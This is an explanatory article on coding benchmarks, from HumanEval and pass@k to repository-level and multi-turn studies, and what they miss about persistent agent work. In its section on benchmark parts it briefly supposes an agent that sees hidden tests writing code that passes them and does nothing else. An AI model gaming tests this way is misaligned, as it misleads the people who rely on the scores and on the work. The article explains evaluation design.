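# Coding benchmarks at the level of functions, repositories and environments, and what they leave out of persistent multi-turn work

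## How coding benchmarks work, and what persistent work adds

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a standard procedure for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models that write software, and companies cite the scores as evidence of what their new models can do. Many of these models now work as coding agents, which repeatedly read and edit files, run commands, and choose their next action based on the output. Developers give work to agents through products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

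In most coding benchmarks, the model receives one written request, starts from a state that the benchmark's makers prepared, works until it stops, and gets one grade. In everyday use, a developer often asks for something, tries it, asks for a change, drops an idea from the day before, and expects the agent to build on its earlier work. It is unclear how well high scores in the one-request format carry over to this kind of work, and several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure this.

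### The parts of a benchmark

A task is a single problem, consisting of a request and a criterion for success. Its starting state can be as little as the first line of a function or as much as a server with software installed. The workspace is the files, installed software and data that the agent works on. Benchmark makers usually put it in a container, a sealed software environment that they can copy exactly, so that every model starts from the same files.

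A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that passes it the task, gives it tools such as a file editor and a command line, and runs the actions it chooses. Claude Code is a harness. A score therefore belongs to a pair. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, is explicit on this: anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. (The guide also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks and records grades.)

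An attempt is one run at one task. A model's results vary from run to run, so testers often have the model make several attempts at each task, and some report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes.

Coding benchmarks usually judge an attempt with hidden tests, small programs that run the submitted work and compare what it does with what it should do. The tests are hidden because an agent that could see them could write code that passes them and does nothing else. To show that a task is solvable, the benchmark's makers check that a reference solution, a known correct answer, passes the tests. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes.

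Hidden tests can wrongly require something that the request left out. Anthropic describes a task in which the agent must write a script but isn't told where to put it, while the tests check only one location. A competent agent can fail that task by putting the script somewhere else. The more requests a benchmark contains, the more chances its makers have to make this mistake.

### Three levels and one example

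Coding benchmarks come in three sizes, and an invented example, the dates in an invoice export, fits all of them.

A function-level benchmark gives the model one prompt and has it write one short piece of code that doesn't depend on any other file. For example, the prompt might ask for a function `format_date` that takes a date and returns it as day/month/year, with leading zeros. Hidden tests then check that the function returns 05/03/2026 for 5 March 2026 and handles a few awkward cases, such as 29 February 2028.

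In a repository-level benchmark, the model must complete, repair or extend a real project of many files. Suppose `format_date` is now part of a bookkeeping program that exports invoices to a spreadsheet file, and a user in New York complains that invoices from late in the evening carry the next day's date. `format_date` works correctly. The program stores times in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, and the export code, two files away, never converts them back to local time. The agent has to find this before it can fix the bug. If it instead subtracts five hours inside `format_date`, the evening invoices will have the right date, but due dates, which the program stores as midnight, will move to the day before.

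An edit causes a regression when it breaks behaviour that worked before. Repository-level benchmarks commonly check for regressions by combining fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the correct change and pass after it, with pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after.

An environment-level benchmark places the agent in a running system, such as a set of apps or a command line, and checks the state in which the agent leaves it. For example, the agent might get a server with a bookkeeping program installed and be asked to export the invoices every night at two, with dates as day/month/year, and serve the file on port 8080. Besides writing code, the agent has to install a web server, schedule the nightly run and get the file permissions right. The tests can check the result without reading the agent's code, by fetching the file from port 8080, looking at the dates and confirming that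 the schedule contains the job.

In all these versions the work is over once the tests have run. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, sort earlier benchmarks by the same levels and find the same limit at each, that the usual unit is one specification followed by one final assessment. Now let the person who wanted the export service come back four times:

1. Let people download the invoices of a single customer.
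2. Add a total for each month at the end of the file.
3. The accountants' new software cannot read these dates. Write them as year-month-day from now on.
4. Delete export files older than thirty days.

The third follow-up reverses part of the original request. Suppose the agent added the monthly totals by reading the month from the fourth and fifth characters of the date text. For 05/03/2026 those characters are "03", so the totals are right and any test run at this point passes. After the next request, the text reads 2026-03-05, its fourth and fifth characters are "6-", and the totals break although nobody wanted them to change. If an agent instead received someone else's clean code just before the third follow-up, with months computed from real dates, it might change one line and pass.

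The general reason, according to Shen and colleagues, is that each decision in code becomes a file layout, a data format or an interface that later work inherits. In conversation, by contrast, a speaker can often repair a poor answer with a better one.

Persistent multi-turn work is a series of requests on one workspace. Each request builds on the agent's earlier work, and earlier requirements still hold unless the user withdraws them.

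### Requests and steps

A request is one message from the user asking for work. A step is one action by the agent, such as running a command or editing a file. A single request to set up the export server might take the agent eighty steps, most of them spent on permissions and a web server that fails to start.

Papers define "turn" differently, so a reader can't learn much from a figure like "200 turns" without the definition. Anthropic uses "multi-turn" for an evaluation in which an agent receives a single task, to build a piece of server software, and loops through tool calls until it has finished. Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *StaminaBench* that their "multi-turn" refers to turns between user and agent, not to tool use within a request. Shen and colleagues call requests "rounds" and use "turns" for exchanges between the agent and its underlying model, so a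 task of 5 to 15 rounds can run to hundreds of turns. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a turn is one user message plus one reply, and the agent may run up to 250 commands within it.

The term "long-horizon" is similarly confusing. It usually describes the size of a job, measured in steps or hours of human labour. A single request that takes 500 steps is long-horizon but involves no persistent multi-turn work, whereas the four follow-ups to the export service are persistent work that might take ten minutes in total. The two are also difficult in different ways. Within one request, the goal stays fixed and the agent can undo a bad decision before anyone sees it. In work that spans several requests, the goal changes after the agent has already delivered something people may rely on.

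Usage logs indicate how many actions an agent takes per human request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four requests, and each request led to around ten actions on average. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per request, and roughly one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. In a single software project, *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) counted 374 human messages and 10,328 agent actions, or about 28 actions per message.

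### Five questions for any benchmark

Labels such as "multi-turn" settle little, so it is safer to take a benchmark's design apart with five questions.

1. What state does the work start from? For the first request it is nearly always a state that the makers prepared. The designs part ways at the second request. Either the agent continues from its own files, or the benchmark swaps in the reference solution and the agent continues from that. The character-counting shortcut in the monthly totals can only come back to hurt an agent that keeps its own files.

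2. How many requests arrive? Sobal and colleagues list one for SWE-bench, the best-known test of repository repair, and they offer a practical explanation for the habit. A well-kept project's history supplies single tasks almost ready-made, because each accepted change comes with its tests. A chain is much harder to extract. The agent's code drifts away from the project's real code, both may be correct, and after a few requests the historical tests no longer fit. Their own way round this is to test only through a fixed interface and ignore the code behind it.

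3. What carries over between requests? Files are the obvious answer, but installed packages, running programs, database contents and the conversation itself may or may not survive. If the files stay and the conversation goes, an agent that meets year-month-day dates has to work out from the code alone whether anybody depends on them. The agent may also keep things of its own. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, separate changes to the software under construction from lasting changes to the agent, such as stored memories or reusable skills. A benchmark that lets both persist without saying so makes its scores hard to interpret: a good result on the fourth follow-up could come from tidy code or from good notes.

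4. Who speaks after the first prompt? It can be nobody, a fixed script, or a simulated user, meaning a second language model that plays the customer. A script is easy to repeat but may answer things the agent never did. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, ran into this when they rebuilt tasks from recorded conversations, because the original user's later messages responded to a different agent's work. Their simulated user therefore stays silent by default and speaks only when the new agent's progress warrants it. What the user says matters too. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, distinguish evolution feedback, which adds or clarifies a requirement, from completion feedback, which reports that something already requested does not work. "Write year-month-day from now on" is evolution feedback. "The monthly totals have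 been wrong since Tuesday" is completion feedback, and it hands the agent a diagnosis that it might never have reached alone.

5. When does grading happen, and against which requirements? Tests can run once at the end or after every request, and they can cover the latest request or everything still in force. If they cover only the latest, the broken totals go unnoticed. If they run only at the end, the totals fail but the grade does not reveal whether they broke at the third follow-up or never worked. Cumulative tests, which run after each request and check the new requirement along with every earlier one still in force, catch the break when it happens. They also demand careful upkeep from the makers, who must retire the day/month/year test at the third follow-up and keep everything else.

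For the export server in its original form, the answers are a prepared server, one request, nothing, nobody, and once at the end against that one request. Benchmarks as different as a ten-line function and a day's work on a live system can have all the same answers.

### How developers use agents

The single-request format matters because many developers do not seem to send one complete request and leave. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest public record of developers' sessions with coding agents, covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. These sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts, or about thirteen per session. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about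 3% of turns.

Outright changes of goal were less common. Baumann and colleagues labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user had a stable goal but kept correcting how the agent pursued it. A benchmark made up mainly of goal changes would therefore misrepresent these users about as badly as one with no follow-ups.

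Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages to assistants that run inside a code editor. Requests to modify existing or half-finished code made up 24.84% of messages, reports of something broken 24.00%, and requests to build something new 5.86%. Tang and colleagues note that SWE-bench and the function-level test HumanEval assume a complete, self-contained description, which the developers in these logs seldom supplied. Even a clear opening message can leave out useful information. *UserSWE* (2026) found that about 53% of 13,530 code-changing sessions with a commercial assistant opened with a definite symptom but no view of its cause.

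Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. They rebuilt complete engineering tasks from recorded sessions. In 87.6% of the tasks, the final requirements depended on something the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message. About 14% of the tasks took several sessions, and developers sometimes withdrew a requirement along the way. The tasks were fairly substantial, since the selection excluded changes under 100 lines. Lu and colleagues then merged each task's final requirements into one statement, so that an agent could work through it without a human present. This is a sensible way to make the test repeatable, but it removes the changes in requirements that the study measured.

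These studies are not fully independent, because Lu's public tasks come from the same logging tool as SWE-chat. The tool records only developers who opt in and work in public repositories, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. The data exclude work that users abandoned entirely. Language models, which make mistakes, assigned most of the labels, including those for pushback.

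The one-request format is still a fair model for work in which a user or an automated pipeline sends a single prompt and collects the result. Anthropic left out these non-interactive runs but describes them as a substantial share of activity. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 1 user message per session for Codex, compared with 3 for Cursor, 5 for Claude Code and 8 for OpenCode.

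A short session can be part of a longer job, though. In the editor chats, developers who opened a new session tended to continue the same task, apparently to clear out a cluttered conversation, so a count of messages per session understates how long the work on one codebase lasts. In the process-modelling project, for example, the developer used 18 sessions over about ten weeks and shipped 20 releases. Of the 317 messages left after removing duplicates and interruptions, 57 corrected a mistake by the agent.

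## HumanEval: one function from one prompt

HumanEval is the best-known function-level benchmark, and the pass@k score comes to most later coding benchmarks through it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it alongside Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.)

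### One problem and how it runs

The benchmark has 164 problems in Python. Each consists of a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (a description of what the function should do), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large share of GitHub, where people post their answers to programming exercises. More than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

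One of the easiest problems has the signature `incr_list(l: list)`. The docstring asks for the list with every element raised by one and gives two examples, one of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` solves it. The largest Codex model solved this problem in about 90% of its attempts, but it solved another, which asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, in only 17%.

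A third problem is harder, and its prompt is a little unusual because it already contains a finished function, `encode_cyclic`. This function splits a text into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each group to the end of that group, so "abcdef" becomes "bcaefd". The model has to write `decode_cyclic`, which reverses this. Codex solved it once in 200 attempts.

The test program gives the model the function's signature and docstring to continue, and stops it when the output starts a new function, a new class or some other statement outside the function. It then runs the result against the tests in a sandboxed container that blocks outside connections, since nobody has checked the code for harmful commands. An attempt counts only if it passes every test, regardless of how the code is written.

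Earlier work often scored a model's program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This penalises correct programs that are written differently, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often matched the reference more closely than correct ones did.

In the 2021 results, which are now outdated, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 11.4% for GPT-J, an open model half its size, and 0% for GPT-3. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions reached 37.7%. Chen and colleagues also tested requests with several operations by chaining simple text operations, such as "convert to lowercase", in one docstring. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

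### Deriving pass@k

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the true value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, though. A tester can only run some number of attempts, n, and count the ones that pass, c. The obvious move is to put c/n in place of p. Chen and colleagues use a different formula:

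pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula comes from counting. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain nothing but failures. The fraction is therefore the share of picks without a success, and one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

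If 3 of 10 attempts pass (n = 10, c = 3), pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − pass@1)^5, gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

An estimator should be right on average over all the outcomes a model can produce. A model with p exactly 0.3 has a true pass@5 of 0.83, but it may pass one or five of its ten attempts instead of three, so an estimator isn't better just because it gives 0.83 when three pass. The counting formula is right on average because any particular five attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^5, which makes the expected share of all-failing picks (1 − p)^5 too.

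The obvious formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, underestimates pass@k on average when p is estimated from a sample. The curve (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so underestimating p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For pass@5 with a true p of 0.3 and ten attempts, the formula averages about 0.76, while the true value is 0.83. The gap shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, and with 50 successes the obvious formula gives 0.944 for pass@10, while the unbiased formula gives 0.948.

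The n attempts in pass@k have to be separate runs of the model. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn against evaluation code that counts a single submission's unit tests as the n attempts and the tests it passes as the c correct ones. This mistake gives a pass@5 of 0.976 to a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests and 1.000 to one that passes 2 of 5, although neither has solved its task.

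Even a correct pass@k is a generous measure, because it applies only when someone can pick out the attempt that worked. The better-trained Codex solved 77.5% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues chose one attempt per problem without running the tests, taking the one with the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%. As Jiang and colleagues point out, an engineer who uses a coding agent runs it once on a task and needs that run to work.

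Chen and colleagues offer repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers work through several versions and bug fixes. The approximation is loose because each sample starts from the same prompt without access to the others, whereas a programmer's second version starts from the first. Drawing more samples also raises the chance that at least one succeeds, while adding requests to a series lowers the chance that all are fulfilled. If an agent fulfils each request with probability 0.9, and attempts are independent, its pass@10 on any one request is almost 1, but its chance of fulfilling ten in a row is about 0.35.

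### What the successors repaired

HumanEval is so small that one problem moves the score by 0.6 percentage points. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which appeared within weeks of it, has 974 problems. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) checked these problems for overlap with their model's training data and released a cleaned-up subset. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes MBPP's problems as entry-level and crowd-sourced, each with a description, a solution and three tests. MBPP therefore has a finer scoring scale than HumanEval but tests each answer less thoroughly.

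Having so few tests per problem turned out to matter. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool that writes extra tests. It has ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, alters them to make many more, discards any that the function was not meant to accept, and checks whether the tested model's code gives the same output as the reference solution on the rest. They used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764.1.

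One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. It passed all the original tests but failed on HumanEval+. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k under the stricter tests ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on HumanEval moved ahead of it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

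Adding tests doesn't correct for contamination, which is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. HumanEval avoided it in 2021 by using newly written problems, but these were published with their solutions on GitHub, where they could end up in later models' training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) therefore keeps collecting new problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so that testers can compare models only on problems newer than their training data. If a model does much better on older problems, memorisation is a likely reason. *LiveCodeBench* found signs of contamination this way, and signs that some models were overfitted to HumanEval, meaning that they did better on it than their general ability would suggest.

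Working programmers spend much of their time combining existing libraries for jobs such as data analysis, but HumanEval hardly tests this. *BigCodeBench* (Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,140 tasks whose solutions have to call a range of library functions. Each task is still to write one function, and the reference solutions average about ten lines.

Benchmarks also commonly become saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. HumanEval has reached this point. *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, describes HumanEval scores as near-perfect for many models. Researchers still use the stricter version, HumanEval+, for controlled experiments. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to measure how the wording of a prompt affects results.

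LiveCodeBench is now largely saturated too. On 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led the Vals AI table with 90.52%, and the top thirty models were within five points of one another. GPT-4.1, a strong model in early 2025, scored 54.67%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new releases, although it notes that models still struggle with the hard problems. Scores also depend on who runs the test. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench*, a page that collects results, lists the largest DeepSeek V4 model at 93.5%, while Vals AI measured about 87.5% for the versions it ran.

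The dates also offer much less protection than they once did. The newest version of the problem set that Vals AI describes ends in 2025, so a model trained on data from 2026 may have seen every problem in it.

### The same problems in pieces

In all these benchmarks, the model gets the whole specification at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took existing single-prompt problems and released them bit by bit, so the two formats can be compared on the same tasks. Their code task has 100 problems, 45 from HumanEval and 55 of medium difficulty from LiveCodeBench, according to *SeDT* (2026), a later study that reuses them.

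"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" cuts each problem into "shards", each with one piece of information. One HumanEval problem asks for a function `below_zero`, which takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the account balance ever drops below zero. In the sharded version, the user first asks for a function that finds out whether an account ever goes negative. In later messages, the user says that the input is a list of whole numbers, that the balance starts at zero and that the function should return True or False, and gives the examples.

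The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini. In each message it reveals at most one shard, chosen to fit the conversation, for instance to answer a question from the model under test. That model isn't told that more information is coming. Whenever it offers a complete function, the tests run. The conversation ends if the function passes; otherwise the user continues with another shard. Only the best attempt counts towards the score, so the sharded format gives a model several chances, while the ordinary format gives it one.

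Any drop in the score could simply mean that information got lost in the cutting and rewording. To check for this, Laban and colleagues also gave each model all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. They had already discarded problems on which this list brought the score below 80% of the original, and two of them reviewed every problem that remained. They tested 15 models, with ten runs per problem in each format. These are the average scores on the code task:

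| Model | Original prompt | All shards in one message | One shard per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The mean score on code falls by about 21 points. Rewording accounts for 6.5 of them, mostly among the weaker models, and spreading the information over several messages accounts for the other 15. The relative loss on code is about 30%, somewhat smaller than the 39% average over all six tasks, which also include database queries and arithmetic problems.

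Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over its ten runs on a problem, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Across all six tasks, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could mostly still solve the problems but did so far less consistently.

For code, this split should be interpreted carefully because each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in ten runs out of ten with the original prompt and in seven out of ten with shards, its aptitude on that problem stays at 100 and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. A moderate fall in the success rate therefore appears as a total loss of reliability. In the terms of the previous section, the average score is pass@1, and aptitude is closer to pass@k with several attempts, which can stay high even when most attempts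 fail.

Models seem to go wrong by answering too soon and then holding on to what they wrote. On the code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 in conversations where the model offered its first full answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 where it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned models to answer early or late, but the programs also fit the explanation. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and even the correct programs from sharded conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from the original prompt. Laban and colleagues think that models fill the gaps with guesses and fail to remove them once the real requirement arrives. Those guesses would then remain in any codebase that someone has to maintain.

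Simple remedies helped only in part. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 over four of the tasks with the original prompts and 59.1 when they were sent in shards. Repeating all earlier shards in every message raised the average to 65.3, and restating everything in one final message raised it to 76.6. Warning the model in a sentence that the user might leave things out added about one point on average, but nearly seven on code. Results still varied widely between runs when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was set to zero.

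Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and the scores did not drop. The models could handle each message by translating the new sentences and leaving the old ones alone. This helps to show that performance suffers when a new message changes what the whole answer should be, rather than whenever a task is spread over several messages. The third follow-up to the export server made such a change when it altered the date format after the monthly totals had come to depend on it.

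The experiment still differs from persistent work in several ways. The full specification is fixed before the conversation begins, so no piece of it contradicts an earlier one. The early messages ask for something incomplete, whereas a developer's first request usually leads to a usable program. The model has no files and cannot run its code. The simulated user doesn't report faults or ask for new features, unlike simulated users in some later benchmarks built on real repositories. Laban and colleagues consider real conversation harder than their setting and expect larger losses there. That is plausible for a chat without tools, but less clearly so for an agent that can test its own work.

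How far the result holds for newer models is uncertain, because the follow-up studies mostly try to fix the problem through training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, found losses of at least 31% on sharded arithmetic problems in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained each model to give the same answers in the sharded conversation as it gave when it had everything in one message, which recovered 75–100% of the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini helped to build the training conversations, but each model learned from its own final answers, which suggests that the models could already solve the problems but tended not to wait for all the information. They did not test code. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a rise from 62.6% to 75.1% after training that rewards a model for holding back an answer when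 it lacks information.

*MAIGO* (2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment on code. It uses sharded versions of all 164 HumanEval problems and grades the final answer instead of the best one. Like the others, it is mainly a training study. The evidence for large losses on code therefore comes from models from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

### What a single function cannot show

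HumanEval and its successors leave out nearly all existing code. Yang and colleagues tested models on real projects by removing 2,324 functions from 58 projects in five languages and asking models to write them again. The best method, GPT-5.4 with a search for relevant code elsewhere in the project, completed 71.7% correctly, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.4 without the search. These functions average 29 lines, longer than HumanEval's, so the surrounding code doesn't explain the whole difference in difficulty. But in a paired comparison, models did better when they could see related functions from the same file, and a self-contained problem can't test whether a model uses such code.

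HumanEval problems also have no follow-up requests, so a poor design has no consequences. For example, the correct Codex answer for `decode_cyclic` that Chen and colleagues print hard-codes the group length, three, as does `encode_cyclic`. If a user then asked for groups of four, an agent that changed only `encode_cyclic` would leave a decoder that still runs but returns scrambled text. An answer that set the group length in one place for both functions would need only one edit, but it would get the same full marks on HumanEval.

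## RepoBench: completing code that depends on other files

Code completion is the editor feature that suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. In a real project, a good suggestion often depends on other files, because programmers define a function once and import it wherever they need it. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2024) is a Python and Java benchmark built around such imports. Its scores come from models that predate today's coding agents, but they show how much completion improves when a model has access to the rest of a repository.

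### Three tasks

Suppose a programmer is editing the export file of the bookkeeping program and is about to write the line that converts invoice times from UTC to local time. The function for this, `to_local`, is in another file, and the export file imports it along with many others. RepoBench breaks the job of suggesting that line into three tasks:

- **Retrieval.** The system sees the last few lines before the cursor and the code of everything the file imports, and picks the one snippet that the next line needs. The easy version offers 5 to 9 candidates and the hard version at least 10.
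- **Completion.** The model receives the imported code, the import statements and up to 30 preceding lines, and writes the next line.
- **Pipeline.** The system does both in sequence, first choosing snippets for the prompt and then predicting the line. The examples average about 44,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in Python and 139,000 in Java, far more than the 6,400 that fit in the prompt in these experiments.

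The line to predict can be the first in its file to use a particular import, a later line that uses the same import, or a line that doesn't depend on another file. The first use is usually the hardest to predict because nothing earlier in the file shows how to use the import.

To limit contamination, Liu, Xu and McAuley took the test lines from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories created between February and August 2023, after the cut-off date of a large code collection that many models trained on. A second version uses code from the last three months of 2023.

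### Exact match and edit similarity

RepoBench doesn't run the predicted code, which would require a working installation of each repository. It compares the predicted line with the line that the programmer wrote. Exact match is the share of predictions that are identical to the original. Edit similarity gives partial credit. A common formula is

edit similarity = 1 − d / m,

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one line into the other, and m is the length of the longer line.

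In this example, the programmer wrote the first line and a model predicted the second:

```
days = [to_local(inv.created) for inv in invoices]
days = [to_local(x.created) for x in invoices]
```

The lines do the same thing, because the name of the loop variable has no effect outside the brackets. The prediction still scores zero on exact match. Its edit similarity is 0.88, since turning one line into the other takes six edits and the longer line has 50 characters. If the model had kept `inv` but called `to_locale`, a function that doesn't exist, the edit similarity would be 0.98 even though the program would crash.

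*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model making this kind of mistake while completing a test for the class `CaseConverter`, which was defined in another file. The model called a method `convert_camel_to_snake`, but the real name was `camel_to_snake`.

CrossCodeEval has about 10,000 examples in four languages, selected more carefully than RepoBench's to ensure that each one needs another file. Ding and colleagues replaced the project's imported classes with empty ones and ran a code checker, which reported every name that had become undefined. They also dropped examples that a small model could complete from the current file alone. On the Python examples, the largest StarCoder model matched 8.8% of lines exactly when it saw only the current file, and 15.7% when a search added snippets from other files. Its edit similarity was already 61% without those snippets, so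 most of its wrong answers must have been fairly similar to the right ones.

Ding and colleagues also report identifier match, which compares only the names in the two lines. This score depends more on whether the model calls the right function, but the harmless `x` would still lower it.

### What the RepoBench scores showed

Liu, Xu and McAuley first tried different prompts on Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time, which OpenAI retired in January 2024. These are the exact-match scores for Python, in percent:

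| Prompt | First use of an import | Later use | No other file needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 preceding lines | 7.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| The same, plus import statements | 22.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| The same, plus imports and the imported code | 28.4 | 43.3 | 41.2 |

Most of the gain on first uses comes from the import statements, which at least give the model the function's name. The code from other files adds another six points. It also helps a little on lines that don't need it, perhaps because it shows the project's coding conventions. This trial's examples come from older repositories, which Codex may have seen in training, so the differences between rows are more informative than the scores.

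On the benchmark's shorter prompts, CodeLlama-34B had the best exact-match score for Python, at 37.4%, and Codex had the best for Java, at 42.5%. An earlier version of the paper, *RepoBench* (2023), gives separate scores for the three kinds of line. In Python, Codex matched 26.7% of first uses and 39.4% of later ones.

Even the best retrieval method ranked the right snippet first on only 19.1% of the hard Python examples, compared with 6.4% for random guessing. In the pipeline task, Codex matched 33.2% of Python lines when the prompt contained only the current file, 34.9% with randomly chosen snippets and 37.1% with snippets ranked by a retrieval model. Weak retrieval still helped, partly because the prompt had room for many snippets, so the right one didn't need to come first.

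### Running the code instead

The obvious remedy for the problems with text comparison is to put the model's code back into the repository and run tests. This is easier with whole functions than with single lines, so later benchmarks mostly ask for functions.

*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduced RepoExec, a set of 355 Python functions with working installations. Language models wrote the tests. When a test expected the wrong result, a program ran the original function and substituted its output. This method produces many tests with little effort, but if the original function has a bug, its wrong output can become the expected result.

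RepoExec also measures how much a solution reuses the repository's existing code, which tests don't check. Its Dependency Invocation Rate is the share of the repository functions, classes and variables used in the original solution that the model's solution also uses. If the original calls four helpers and the model calls three of them, the rate is 75%. GPT-4o had a higher rate than CodeLlama-34B (81% versus 69%) but passed the tests on fewer problems (37% versus 41%). Le Hai and colleagues found that models without instruction training sometimes rewrote a helper that was already in their prompt. Such a solution can pass every test even though it duplicates a function the project already has.

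Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DevEval*, collected 1,874 functions from 117 Python repositories and used the projects' own tests. Thirteen developers spent about 674 hours in total writing descriptions of the functions. Li and colleagues then varied how much of the surrounding code the model saw. GPT-4 solved 17.4% of the tasks with only the description and the function's signature, 47.4% when it also saw the code above the function in the same file, and 53.0% when it saw the code below as well. The projects they surveyed averaged 1.1 million tokens, too many for GPT-4, which could read 128,000. All the added code came from the function's own file, so the experiment doesn't show what the other files would have added.

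The same group built *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the 2026 *EVOCODE-BENCH*) to deal with contamination. It has 275 functions from 25 repositories created between October 2023 and February 2024, and the group planned to replace the functions with newer ones about every six months. GPT-4 scored 7.3% without context and 20.7% with the surrounding file. When asked without context to write a function that clears a program's cache directories, GPT-4 made up a field for their location, although the file already had helper functions for finding them.

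The evidence is mixed on whether memorisation explains GPT-4's drop from 53.0% on DevEval to 20.7% on EvoCodeBench. If GPT-4 had memorised the older repositories in DevEval, it should have been better at naming their internal functions without seeing them. But it named only 17% of the functions and other elements it needed on DevEval, compared with 22% on EvoCodeBench. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways. For instance, a language model wrote the descriptions for EvoCodeBench, and some of these may have been harder to follow.

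The most recent of these benchmarks is PolyCodeEval, from October 2026. Besides the function tasks in the previous section, it has tasks to write a whole file or a whole repository, all based on the same 58 projects. The projects' own tests were patchy, running only 31% of the lines on average in the Java projects, so Yang and colleagues had a model write more tests until every project reached at least 85%.

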